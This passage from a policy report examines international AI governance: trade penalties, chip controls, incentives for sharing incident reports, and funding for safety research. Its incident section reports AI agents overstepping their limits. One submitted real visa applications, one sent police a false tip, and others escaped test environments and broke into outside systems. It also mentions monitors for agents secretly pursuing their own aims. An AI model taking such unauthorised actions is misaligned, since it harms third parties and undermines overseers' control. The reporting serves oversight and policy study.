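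Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, doubt that chips will continue to provide enough leverage. They call export controls "structurally transient" because better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to build a dangerous system, and anyone can already download many capable models. They propose instead that democracies form a coalition and admit AI services to their markets only if the services meet safety standards that outsiders can verify. Digital border measures would block uncertified "agentic" services, which carry out tasks by themselves.

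To make checking easy, suppliers would provide cryptographic receipts, which are very hard to forge and show, for example, which version of a model did the work. Catalini and colleagues expect developers to compete on verified performance once safety becomes a condition of profit. The proposal takes up only three paragraphs of a long paper and includes no estimate of how much market access a country would have to lose before it changed its policy.

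| Proposal | What members withhold | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Sales of AI products in members' markets, and possibly chips | Governments of large markets and of countries that make chips |
| Belfield | Advanced AI chips | A few companies and the governments that regulate them |
| Catalini and colleagues | Sales of AI services in the coalition's markets | Governments of the largest democracies |

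All three proposals reward countries for regulating their own developers, but none makes access depend on paying for shared tests or research. Members could add a payment to the conditions of certification, much as clubs charge dues. Without one, a country could pass every check and still contribute nothing to the evaluations that others publish. Catalini and colleagues recognise that evaluation tools and records of past failures are public goods that markets undersupply, but they look to government funding for these rather than to the coalition.

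### Whether members can carry out the threat

The dispute over chips is about how AI will develop. Belfield acknowledges that his proposal assumes progress will keep requiring ever more computing power, and that it would be much less compelling if methods that need less caught up. Catalini and colleagues expect them to catch up. If they are right, a country outside a chip agreement will lose less each year, until it would lose less by staying out than by joining.

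Market access should last longer, because it depends on having customers rather than a technical lead. But software is harder to stop at a border than a machine, and Trager and colleagues acknowledge that export controls would have to evolve to deal with it. Models that people can already download are also a problem for the coalition of democracies, because a company inside the coalition can run one on its own computers without importing any service.

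Governments lose track of chips after they are sold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that US export controls depend on someone being able to check who is using a chip and for what, detect smuggling through third countries, and stop banned users from renting computing power over the internet, but the controls themselves provide none of these abilities. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, examine methods that the United States could introduce in about a year to check where chips are, whether buyers are legitimate, and whether anyone is using the computing power for a prohibited purpose. They suggest that the same methods could help monitor future international agreements. Until some of these methods are in use, a country that loses its certificate might still get chips.

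Governments could also withhold the newest models, as the dispute over Britain's access showed, but withholding them from one country alone is difficult. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) reports that Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice after the US order of June 2026, so even Americans lost access to the two models. It says international users regained access to the more widely used one on 1 July. A club that did this to punish one free rider would also punish its own members, who would soon want it to stop. Developers could reduce the problem by building better identity checks in advance.

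### Waste and missing members

Withholding safety findings is a poor way to punish states that don't contribute. Suppose a finding about a security flaw is worth $5 million to each of 20 states and costs nothing to share. If the members of an agreement keep it from three states outside it, this wastes $15 million of value and saves the members nothing. The flaw also remains in the outsiders' systems, where an attacker could use it against the members.

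Members could instead publish the finding and withhold something else. Chips are better suited to this because they are rival. While they are in short supply, as Belfield says the best ones are, a chip that one country can't buy goes to another buyer. Tariffs cause some trade losses, but these are small in Nordhaus's model. With a carbon price of $25 and a tariff of 1%, six regions stay out, and trade losses are $0.4 billion a year against gains of $34 billion. With full participation there are no trade losses. This approach is weaker if the target holds out, because members then bear the losses from the penalty every year without getting the contribution.

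Holdouts are a bigger worry for AI than for the climate. If ten small countries stay out of a climate club, the others can still prevent most of the damage. Containing dangerous models is closer to a weakest-link problem, so an agreement that included 18 of 20 states might achieve little if the other two hosted the developers with the most dangerous models. Such holdouts may also be the hardest to pressure. A state with a large home market, its own chips and its own advanced models loses less than others when foreigners refuse to trade with it. Of the possible outsiders, China comes closest to this description.

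The United States is an even more awkward case because it controls much of what the other members would want to withhold. While its president opposes what he calls "globalist" regulation, a club would probably have to rely on the markets of its other members. This could still work. Trager and colleagues note that the European Union's data protection law influenced company policies and government regulation in at least 120 countries, partly because companies wanted to keep their European customers. But a company gives up much less by complying with privacy rules than by surrendering a lead in AI.

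Trager and colleagues try to make joining easier as well as giving states more to lose from exclusion. National regulators would deal with the developers, so a leading state wouldn't have to open its laboratories to international inspectors. The organisation could monitor companies on behalf of poorer states that lack the staff, and it or another body would share safe AI technology. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that the regime could begin with a few major players and expand from there.

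They also discuss a small club of like-minded countries, which could start sooner and whose members would trust one another with more information. But countries outside it might see its standards as less legitimate and ignore them. They suggest that minimum standards could apply to everyone while a smaller group adopted stricter ones. They exclude AI built for armed forces and intelligence services from the proposal because they expect military agreements to take longer. A government could therefore hold a civilian certificate while running a risky military project.

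### Trade law and retaliation

Nordhaus disagrees with Trager and colleagues about whether existing trade law would allow the penalties they propose, mainly because the penalties are different. Nordhaus's tariff applies to all of a country's exports, including goods that have nothing to do with carbon. He thinks it would be unwise to fit this tariff into the existing exceptions and wants governments to amend trade law instead, to permit the tariffs and forbid retaliation. Those amendments would need wide agreement, including from countries that expect to pay the tariffs.

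Trager and colleagues argue that restrictions on AI products and the inputs used to make them are compatible with the law at first sight. World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements let governments restrict trade to protect life and health or essential security interests, provided they don't discriminate arbitrarily. A restriction may also have to pass a "necessity test", which looks at four things:

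- how important the public interest is
- how much the measure contributes to protecting it
- how far the measure restricts trade
- whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available

They expect a well-designed measure to pass if it reduces the risk, and think that basing it on agreed international standards would help. Their case is weaker for ordinary goods, such as a safe shoe that a certified country might ban because an uncertified AI system helped design it. They say only that the exceptions "can arguably" cover how a product was made as well as the product itself.

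Broad penalties therefore put more pressure on outsiders than narrow ones do, but are harder to defend in law. Narrow penalties may cost a country too little to persuade it to join, a weakness Nordhaus also found in taxes on carbon content. They might work better for an AI club than for a climate club if AI became part of most exported goods and services.

A lawful penalty can still provoke retaliation, which Nordhaus's example for the United States assumes away. If outsiders responded with tariffs, joining would still be worthwhile unless those tariffs cost the United States more than $44.1 billion a year. That margin depends on the $36.7 billion of trade gains, which a smaller economy couldn't expect. Retaliation over AI might also be more targeted, since a country that supplied minerals or components for chips could stop exporting them to the club.

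Nordhaus himself warns that today's open trading system took decades to negotiate, and that governments should tie other goals to it only if the benefits justify the danger. Supporters of a club can point to a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others, cited by Trager and colleagues. It found that most international treaties had failed to produce their intended effects, and that those with enforcement provisions linked to trade and finance were the most likely to succeed. But governments may accept such provisions mainly where they already have strong reasons to cooperate, in which case the provisions explain only part of those treaties' success.

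### Whether such a framework is still voluntary

Nordhaus answers this objection by calling all international agreements "essentially voluntary", including those that penalise outsiders, because under international law a treaty binds only states that consent to it. A country could refuse to join the proposed AI organisation without breaking any law, and a member could leave if it accepted the loss of trade.

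That answer is right about legal form, but it stretches the word "voluntary" if staying out would wreck a country's economy. What the country would have had without the agreement matters. If members create something new, such as cheap licences for technology they developed together, an outsider has merely declined an offer and is no worse off than before. If they take away market access that the outsider already had, possibly under WTO rules, they are sanctioning it for not joining. Such an arrangement doesn't fit a definition of "voluntary" under which parties may ignore a framework without legal penalty. It is plainly not voluntary for exporters, since customs officials will stop their goods whether or not they agreed to anything.

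A framework can therefore stay fully voluntary if its members can offer a new benefit that is worth more than free riding and that they can withhold from non-contributors. The argument against voluntary frameworks applies when they can't. Members then have to threaten to take away something outsiders already have, which requires trade laws and usually domestic laws with fines. The AI summits and the network of testing institutes control neither markets nor chips, so they couldn't make such a threat unless their member governments passed those laws.

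## Sharing red-teaming findings and incident reports

A company that finds a fault in its own AI system can keep the finding secret. Members of a voluntary framework could therefore share such findings only with one another, as a reward for contributing, which is possible for few other parts of safety work. But this depends on companies disclosing what they find, and the most useful reports tend to be the ones a company has most reason to hide. If a company withholds a finding, the other members may not know it exists.

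### One finding from discovery to disclosure

While testing a model in 2026, Anthropic told it to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems.

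A company has to notice an incident before it can report it, and noticing it can take months. In another Anthropic test, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Hoefer writes that Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay, but most of it came before anyone at Anthropic knew what had happened, so a promise to share findings wouldn't have shortened it much. Earlier detection requires detailed logs and people to check them, which costs money even when there is nothing to find.

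The company then has to decide whom to tell and how much. Anthropic informed the State Department about the visa applications. It also published a report that confirmed several incidents without naming the systems involved, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. Recipients differ in what they can do with a report and in the risk they pose to the company.

| Recipient | What it can do with the report | What the company risks |
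|---|---|---|
| The affected organisation | Undo the damage and close the opening | A claim for compensation |
| A government | Warn others and look for patterns across companies | An investigation or stricter rules |
| Other developers | Check their own models and test environments for the same fault | Helping a competitor |
| The public | Compare companies and build new tests | Lost customers, and attackers who copy the method |

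A candid report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. Several US senators have pushed for civil and criminal liability when people misuse advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Such a law could make disclosure even riskier.

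Attackers may also read a published report. With ordinary software, people who find a flaw usually tell the maker privately and publish the details once a fix is available. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that this practice doesn't suit AI agents, because when an agent finds and uses access it shouldn't have, "there's no patch to issue". So the details may never become harmless. A company can still explain which control failed without giving the steps to repeat the attack, though this makes it harder for other developers to test their systems against the attack.

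### When companies share and when they wait

Economists have studied the same problem in computer security. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models firms that protect themselves by spending money and by learning from each other. Sharing lets each firm reach a given level of security at lower cost, so they all gain if they all share. But each firm would like to receive the others' information and withhold its own, so firms need some further incentive to share.

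Suppose ten developers each discover one fault a year. Disclosing a fault costs its discoverer $2 million in staff time and bad publicity, and the information is worth $5 million to each of the other nine. If all ten share, each gains 9 × 5 − 2 = $43 million a year. A developer that keeps its own fault secret while the other nine share gains $45 million.

A members-only exchange can expel a developer that hides a fault to save $2 million, and a year outside would cost the developer $43 million. The other members can apply this penalty only if they learn about the fault. If they always expel a member for the year after they catch it, the member should disclose as long as the chance of getting caught is above 2 ÷ 43, or about 5%.

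Now suppose disclosing one embarrassing fault would cost $20 million in lawsuits and lost customers. Disclosure then makes sense only if the chance of getting caught is above 20 ÷ 43, or about 47%. The exchange would receive reports of many minor faults but miss many serious ones.

A company's chance of being caught hiding an incident seems to depend on whether the incident reaches anyone outside the company. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that AI companies often disclosed their agents' breakouts weeks or months afterwards, in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the think tank GovAI, adds that some incidents became public through the companies that agents had broken into or through government testers. A near miss, in which an agent tries to cross a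 boundary and fails, leaves no victim to report it. Krell expects reports of near misses to be the most valuable, but near misses may also be the easiest incidents to hide.

Companies may also wait to disclose a fault when several of them know about it. Suppose two developers know about a fault they share. If either discloses it, suppliers fix the underlying problem and each developer gains $5 million, but disclosing costs the developer that does it $2 million. A developer that alone knew about the fault would disclose it and come out $3 million ahead. When both know, each would prefer that the other disclose it, which game theorists call a volunteer's dilemma. If both follow the same strategy, each stays silent 40% of the time, because that is the rate at which the other gains as much from disclosing as from waiting. Both therefore stay silent in 16% of cases. With ten developers, the chance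 that nobody discloses rises to about 36%.

Sharing could also lead companies to do less testing of their own. In Gordon and colleagues' model, each firm spends less on security when firms share information, and total security can go up or down. A developer that spent $10 million on tests might receive findings worth another $4 million of testing. If it then cut its own spending to $7 million, it would be better protected than before, but if it cut spending to $5 million, it would be less protected.

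Gal-Or and Ghose (2005) were more optimistic in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*. In their model of competing firms, sharing information and spending on security reinforce each other, and sharing is more valuable when the firms' products are closer substitutes. This should make the leading AI developers, which sell very similar products, good candidates for sharing, but both models treat the firm as the victim of an attack. An AI developer may instead have to report that its own product attacked somebody else, or share a safety finding that would also help rivals build more capable models.

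### Copying attempts and safety incidents

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do share findings when they are the victims. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, they use the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit they founded with Microsoft in 2023, to exchange information about attempts to copy their models. The copiers use distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. Developers often distil their own models to make smaller versions, but the companies' terms of service forbid outsiders to distil them to build competing products.

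The companies want to detect and stop the attempts and identify who is responsible. A copier blocked by one company can turn to another, so a warning from one is useful to the other two. Most of the benefit goes to the companies themselves, which keep customers they would otherwise have lost. US officials have estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American labs billions of dollars in profit each year, though this figure comes from a single anonymous source. The public also benefits somewhat, since a copied model may lack the safeguards of the original.

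OpenAI confirmed it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. People familiar with the effort told Hindustan Times it remained limited because the companies weren't sure what competition law allowed them to share. Competition law is mainly meant to stop rivals from fixing prices or dividing up customers. Warning rivals about an attack is usually easier to defend than discussing prices or release dates with them, but a joint decision to turn away a customer could look like collusion whatever the motive. Legal doubt can therefore hold back sharing even when every participant expects to benefit from it.

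The Open Secure AI Alliance wants to collect reports that are less comfortable to write. The chipmaker Nvidia announced the alliance on 27 July 2026, six days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish AI models. On 4 August the alliance proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) describes how it would work:

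1. An organisation confidentially reports an incident, a misbehaving agent or a near miss.
2. The alliance analyses the report and notifies anyone affected.
3. It compares reports to find control failures that keep recurring among its members.
4. It recommends precautions based on that evidence.

Under the draft, the exchange would focus on shared learning instead of blame, and it would be governed independently so that no single company controls the findings. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the exchange could also publish reusable tests, detection rules and guidance on responding to incidents. The original reports would then be a club good, while the lessons drawn from them would be a public good.

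SiliconANGLE counted more than 120 members on 4 August, up from about two dozen founders. The members included BlackRock, Capital One and Visa, but not Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The alliance was eight days old and still inviting comments on the draft, so the absence of these three AI developers is weak evidence about what they would do once the exchange was running.

### Why the labs might join one effort and not the other

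The two cases fit the idea that voluntary bodies work best when members can keep the benefits to themselves. The labs joined the effort that protects their own profits but had not joined the one that would turn their reports into guidance for everybody.

But the exchange would keep the reports themselves confidential, so the two efforts differ less in excludability than they seem to. A bigger difference is that a company reporting a copying attempt is the injured party, whereas a company reporting an incident may be admitting that it injured someone else. Fear of lawsuits would keep the labs away from SAFE even if only members could use its guidance.

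The alliance's purpose may also make OpenAI and Anthropic hesitate to send it reports of their worst failures. Both companies sell access to closed models, while the alliance's leading members promote open ones. The alliance exists to build and share open AI tools, according to SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026), and its founders complain that too much of the infrastructure for AI security is closed. Hugging Face had tried to use leading closed models to analyse the attack on its systems, but their safeguards blocked the work, so it switched to an open Chinese model. The draft rules would treat open and proprietary systems equally, but that may not be enough to reassure OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft, however, helped found the Forum and has contributed software to the alliance, so a company can evidently take part in both.

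Other members also gave the alliance software, including Okta's tools for managing the identity of AI agents and two security tools from Palo Alto Networks. These companies can expect some publicity and perhaps new customers in return. But they are still giving useful code away, which counts against a strict version of the claim that voluntary bodies suit only excludable benefits.

The labs did make some of their incidents public. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, and ten days later Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had attacked real targets during tests. The labs may also exchange incident reports privately, through the Forum or otherwise, and outsiders would then see only their absence from the alliance.

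Legal and reputational risk therefore explains the contrast at least as well as excludability does. Better evidence would come from findings that a group can keep private but that don't embarrass the company reporting them. In July 2026 the White House announced a group for sharing such findings, in which AI developers and providers of essential services, such as hospitals, banks and energy networks, would share information about software vulnerabilities that advanced AI systems had identified. The Straits Times' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* reports that the group is also meant to prevent duplicated work.

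A developer whose model finds a flaw in a hospital's software has little to be ashamed of, and the hospital can use the finding immediately. Both have a reason to keep it private until the hospital repairs the flaw. If developers contribute readily to this group but send few reports about their own models elsewhere, that would suggest that embarrassment and liability are the main obstacles to reporting. The comparison would be imperfect because the government organised the group under an executive order, and a company may take part only to win the government's goodwill. Sean Cairncross, the White House's cyber director, said the developers included some that make open-source models, but did not say which developers were involved.

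### Demands for reports and protection for those who report

Anthropic's visa applications led the US government to take a more active role in incident reporting. Trump had set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October 2026. ("Super intelligence" is his administration's term for AI in general.) *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the visa incident spurred the task force's first "action", a statement on 9 October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to repair any harm.

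The task force called this a national security duty, UA.News reports, but the announcement did not specify how anyone would check compliance or what the penalties might be. About a week later, Jay Clayton, who heads the task force, cited the visa incident to explain why it was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). No federal law required AI companies to report safety incidents, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, and the task force has no regulatory powers. The White House accord also set no deadlines for reporting.

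Meanwhile, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary guidance on control incidents and near misses. Hoefer explains that the agencies define a control incident as one in which an AI agent breaks its operator's restrictions by taking significant actions that nobody instructed. The visa applications seem to qualify. The definition excludes attacks in which an outsider tricks the agent into misbehaving, because the agent isn't the primary cause. The guidance defines near misses separately and creates channels for reporting both to the agencies. The agencies also ask developers to preserve evidence, investigate root causes and strengthen controls before restarting a system.

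These definitions would matter even more in a law, since a company can ignore whatever falls below the legal threshold. GovAI notes that California already requires some incident reports, but officials there said the Hugging Face attack didn't meet the state's threshold. OpenAI did notify authorities in the European Union, but the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation, which GovAI argues is essential to understand why a system misbehaved.

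In November the task force moved from issuing warnings to proposing incentives. It recommended that federal agencies limit companies' liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, possibly longer, to encourage AI companies to report serious ones, an administration official told Bloomberg. Accounts differ on who would be protected. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes protection for companies whose reasonable defences an AI-driven attack had overwhelmed. CNA likewise reports that the task force discussed how operators of critical infrastructure could come forward without fear of legal consequences. Protecting the victim of an attack is easier to justify than protecting the developer whose agent carried it out.

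In the ten-developer example, legal protection that cut the cost of disclosing the embarrassing fault from $20 million to $5 million would lower the required chance of getting caught from about 47% to about 12%. Without that protection, a $50 million fine for hiding the fault would lower it to about 22%, but a voluntary exchange cannot impose fines.

Broad protection from liability gives a company less reason to prevent accidents. The senators who want more liability argue that it would make companies work harder to prevent attacks by rogue agents. A narrower rule could stop courts and regulators from using a company's report itself as evidence but leave the company liable if they can prove the harm in other ways. The company would then lose little by being candid.

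Existing legal protection for sharing was uncertain. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that monitor their networks for threats in ways that might otherwise break surveillance laws. Industry groups consider it essential for sharing information about digital threats, but CNA reported in November that it would expire in December.

On 3 December the task force met the companies that had signed the White House accord and set dates for some of their promises. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 and to establish minimum internal controls by the end of January. The White House statement, as relayed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), includes no date for an incident-reporting system.

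#### An international registry

On 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body in an open letter (Report, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, 2026). The body would keep a registry of significant incidents and set standards for containing models capable of cyberattacks. The scientists thought the registry should eventually be public. They also wanted developers to disconnect models capable of cyberattacks from outside networks at first, and argued that the industry's voluntary commitments were not enough.

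A registry would let a developer in one country learn from an accident in another without belonging to any club. Delaying publication would give victims time to repair their systems and might make companies less reluctant to report. But the registry would depend on reports from governments or companies, and if reporting were optional, it would probably miss the same embarrassing incidents as a private exchange. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had told Reuters a few days earlier that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems, so she might not support the proposal.

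### What rival states can share safely

Governments that see each other as rivals have further reasons to withhold findings. Bucknall, Siddiqui and 20 colleagues examined this problem for research on AI safety. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, describe four risks:

- The joint work might make AI systems everywhere more capable, including in dangerous ways.
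- It might help the rival more than it helps the state that shares.
- A state might have to reveal other secrets, such as weaknesses in its power grid or communications.
- The rival might abuse the cooperation, for example by building a hidden way into shared software.

They then looked at how serious these risks are in four areas of research.

| Area | Example | Main concerns | A safer way to cooperate |
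|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a developer used | Inspectors may see other secrets, and a partner may plant a flaw | Develop the methods openly and reward people who find flaws |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | A state may push for standards that favour its own companies | Stick to established knowledge and avoid military subjects |
| Infrastructure | Shared computers for safety research | A partner may use them to build dangerous systems | Share general software for running tests |
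| Evaluations | Measuring how well a model can carry out a cyberattack | Methods that reveal a model's full ability may also improve it | Test for less sensitive problems, such as false or biased answers |

Bucknall and colleagues consider verification and protocols easier areas for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluations, though they don't advise against cooperating on the latter two. They assess only the risks of cooperating in each area and leave the benefits for later work. Cooperation in an area could therefore be safe and still do little to reduce danger.

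Red-teaming findings fall under evaluations, one of the harder areas for cooperation. Testers often look for instructions that get the best performance out of a model, to learn what a skilled attacker could do with it. Bucknall and colleagues mention the instruction to "think step by step", which testers found useful. It also improved models' performance on many tasks, and some developers later built it into their systems. A test for a dangerous ability can also help a rival that wants to develop that ability, since the rival can use the score to measure its progress.

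A state sometimes gains from giving a finding to a rival even if it gets nothing in return. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. An accidental Soviet explosion could have started a war, so sharing the designs made Americans safer too, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. A method for preventing AI agents from leaving a test environment might meet both conditions, but a description of how an agent got out and broke into a company's computers probably wouldn't.

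The incident channel that the United States and China agreed to create in September 2026 will need a common definition of an incident and warnings about actual incidents. The two governments could agree on a definition without revealing much. Warnings would be more sensitive, and Delo reports that neither country's leading companies currently give their government the information the channel would need. China's government has extensive power over its technology companies, but it divides supervision among several agencies, some of which lack technical expertise. Many of the country's best experts work at private research institutes that can't demand access to the most advanced models or inspect a company's internal logs.

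## Paying for shared evaluation and safety research

Sharing a safety finding costs little, but producing one requires yearly funding for salaries, computing power and access to models. The table compares five arrangements for AI with two older international bodies, CERN (the European particle physics laboratory) and the World Health Organization (WHO, the United Nations health agency).

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who decides | Who can stop paying | Raised or budgeted |
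|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) | British taxpayers | British ministers | The British government | £60 million a year until 2029/30, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 |
| International network of AI institutes | Each member, in staff time and computing power | The members jointly | Any member | No known common budget |
| NIST AI Consortium | More than 280 organisations, in kind | NIST | Any member | No published total |
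| AI Safety Fund | Four AI companies and several philanthropists | The companies' industry body | Any donor | Over $10 million since October 2023 |
| Alignment Project | Governments, companies and philanthropists | AISI, with outside reviewers | Any donor | £27 million since July 2025 |
| CERN | Member states, by a formula | A council of the members | A member that gives notice and leaves | Over a billion Swiss francs a year |
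| WHO | Member states' dues and voluntary gifts | The members, and donors for the gifts they earmark | Any donor, or a member that leaves | About $4.2 billion for 2026–27 |

### One state pays

AISI has by far the largest budget of the five AI arrangements. In its research spending plans, DSIT (2025), Britain's science and technology ministry, budgeted £66 million for the institute in the financial year 2025/26 and £240 million for the following four years. The later funding comes to £60 million a year, a 9% cut before inflation, which DSIT describes as enough to maintain current operations. The Greek news site Reporter.gr confuses the two periods when it writes that the British government allotted the institute £240 million in 2025 and that its annual budget is about £66 million.

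HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for AISI but gave no period for spending it. If the institute spent it over the same four years, its average budget would rise from £60 million to £90 million a year.

Two days before the announcement, governments and companies around the world shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Ministers had probably settled the budget before then, but AI models had also been involved in several security incidents in the preceding months. A state that becomes more worried about AI should be willing to pay for more testing, whatever its partners do.

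Funding AISI also benefits Britain itself. techUK, the British technology industry's trade association, calls AISI a source of "technical expertise and influence" in *Budget Bytes* (2026) and expects the new money to give Britain more credibility abroad. The association had asked the government to increase the institute's funding. Technology companies benefit when taxpayers pay for testing, so they have good reason to lobby for public funding instead of paying for the tests themselves.

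When there is only one funder, nobody has to negotiate how to split the bill, but the work depends on that funder. DSIT says its figures are only a guide and that it may take money away from work that doesn't deliver the expected results. British ministers also choose the institute's priorities. In 2025 they changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and put more emphasis on crime and national security. Other countries can use AISI's published work but have no vote on its research topics.

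Britain also supports the International AI Safety Report, in which a large group of scientists led by Yoshua Bengio reviews the evidence on what advanced AI can do and how to manage the risks. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) describes the report as UK-funded. A review of this kind is close to a best-shot good, because one thorough report serves every government and a second adds much less. Having a single funder is therefore quite efficient. If Britain stopped supporting it, a panel of 40 researchers established by the UN's 193 member states could partly replace it. The panel published its first assessment in July 2026.

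### Members contribute staff, data and software

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links national testing institutes, began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its founding members were nine countries and the European Union. In its joint tests, several institutes run the same tasks on the same model, often each in its own language, and then compare methods and results. The network doesn't seem to have a common budget, so each government pays for its own staff and computing power and can stop at any time.

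The present arrangement works well when each member wants the shared task done anyway. Japan's institute, for example, needs to know whether a model behaves safely in Japanese. If it uses the same method as the others, its partners get a comparable result at almost no extra cost to Japan. But no member has an obvious reason of its own to do other necessary work, such as maintaining the shared software, repeating other institutes' tests to check them, and covering the languages of countries that have no institute. A common budget could pay for this work, which a member now has to do as a favour.

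Finlay, head of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, calls the network one of the most tangible results of the AI summits and wants governments to strengthen it. But a member with little money can't contribute much. The US centre's $10 million a year has to cover its domestic work as well as any joint tests.

The NIST AI Consortium also collects in-kind contributions, mostly from companies, universities and non-profits. NIST announced it in February 2024 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium. According to MeriTalk (2026), it grew to more than 280 organisations, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, and NIST renamed it on 29 May 2026. Members can contribute expertise, products, data or models. They work in six groups on subjects including evaluation methods, documentation, and chemical and biological security.

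FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST hasn't published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, so it is hard to tell how much work the consortium has produced. A company can join, gain some prestige and do very little without outsiders knowing. NIST also controls the agenda. In 2026 it widened the consortium's purpose to include promoting American AI and told existing members to sign an amendment accepting the change. A company that had joined to work on safety could leave, but it couldn't take back the work it had already done.

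Gifts in kind can also look more generous than they are. OpenAI and Anthropic will support Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab with up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice the £100 million the government is investing. The companies set the price of the credits. If providing £1 of credits costs them 40p in computing power, the full £200 million would cost them £80 million. The lab can't use the credits to pay staff, and using them makes it more dependent on the two companies' models.

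### Donors pool money

Cash is more flexible, and two funds have collected it for AI safety research without any legal power to demand it.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supported the AI Safety Fund, together with philanthropic donors such as Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the fund is worth over $10 million, began in October 2023 and has made two rounds of grants. The second round gave more than $5 million to 11 projects, chosen from over 100 proposals. The projects include a study of whether AI agents can carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm, and a monitor for detecting when an agent is secretly pursuing its own aims.

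An independent non-profit, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund at first. The Frontier Model Forum took over when Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing (the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*). Member companies' fees fund the Forum, and the companies' representatives sit on its board (the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*). AI developers therefore now oversee the body that decides who gets money to study their models. No evidence has emerged that this has influenced the grants, but this fund needs an independent manager more than most because its donors develop the models its grantees study.

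The Forum plans to spend the "remaining funds" on narrow projects aimed at urgent bottlenecks, which suggests that the donors don't intend to refill the fund. Spread over three years, $10 million is a little over $3 million a year from all the donors together. AISI's planned budget for a single year is about $80 million, eight times the fund's advertised total.

AISI runs the second fund, the Alignment Project, which supports research on making AI systems do what people intend. It started in July 2025 with just over £15 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that Amazon's cloud computing business and Anthropic would also give researchers computing power. In February 2026 six more backers joined, and the total rose to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

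AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes how it chose the projects:

1. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries.
2. Staff judged each one on criteria such as relevance, feasibility and the team's ability, and shortlisted 101.
3. The shortlisted teams worked with AISI to improve their plans and budgets.
4. Expert reviewers and a board assessed the full proposals and chose 60.

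The grant recipients come from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000. Donors gave up control over individual grants, which is unusual for voluntary funding. In return, each got a share in a much larger programme and didn't need its own experts to assess 800 applications.

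The new gifts from OpenAI and others seem to have added to the earlier ones, since the total rose by the full £12 million of additional funding. The simple crowding-out model predicts a smaller rise, because the first donors would cut back when new ones arrived. The full increase is only weak evidence against crowding out, because the first donors had already announced their support and couldn't easily withdraw it. They could still give less next time.

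AISI said in February 2026 that applications for another round of funding would open in the summer. Its website *The Alignment Project* now says that applications are closed and that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although AISI expects to offer other academic grants. Pooled gifts can start projects quickly, but a researcher who needs five years to train a team can't rely on a fund that may not reopen.

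### Fixed shares at CERN and voluntary money at the WHO

CERN's members owe assessed contributions under its founding treaty. The treaty bases each member's share on its national income, averaged over three recent years:

member's share = member's national income ÷ combined national income of all members

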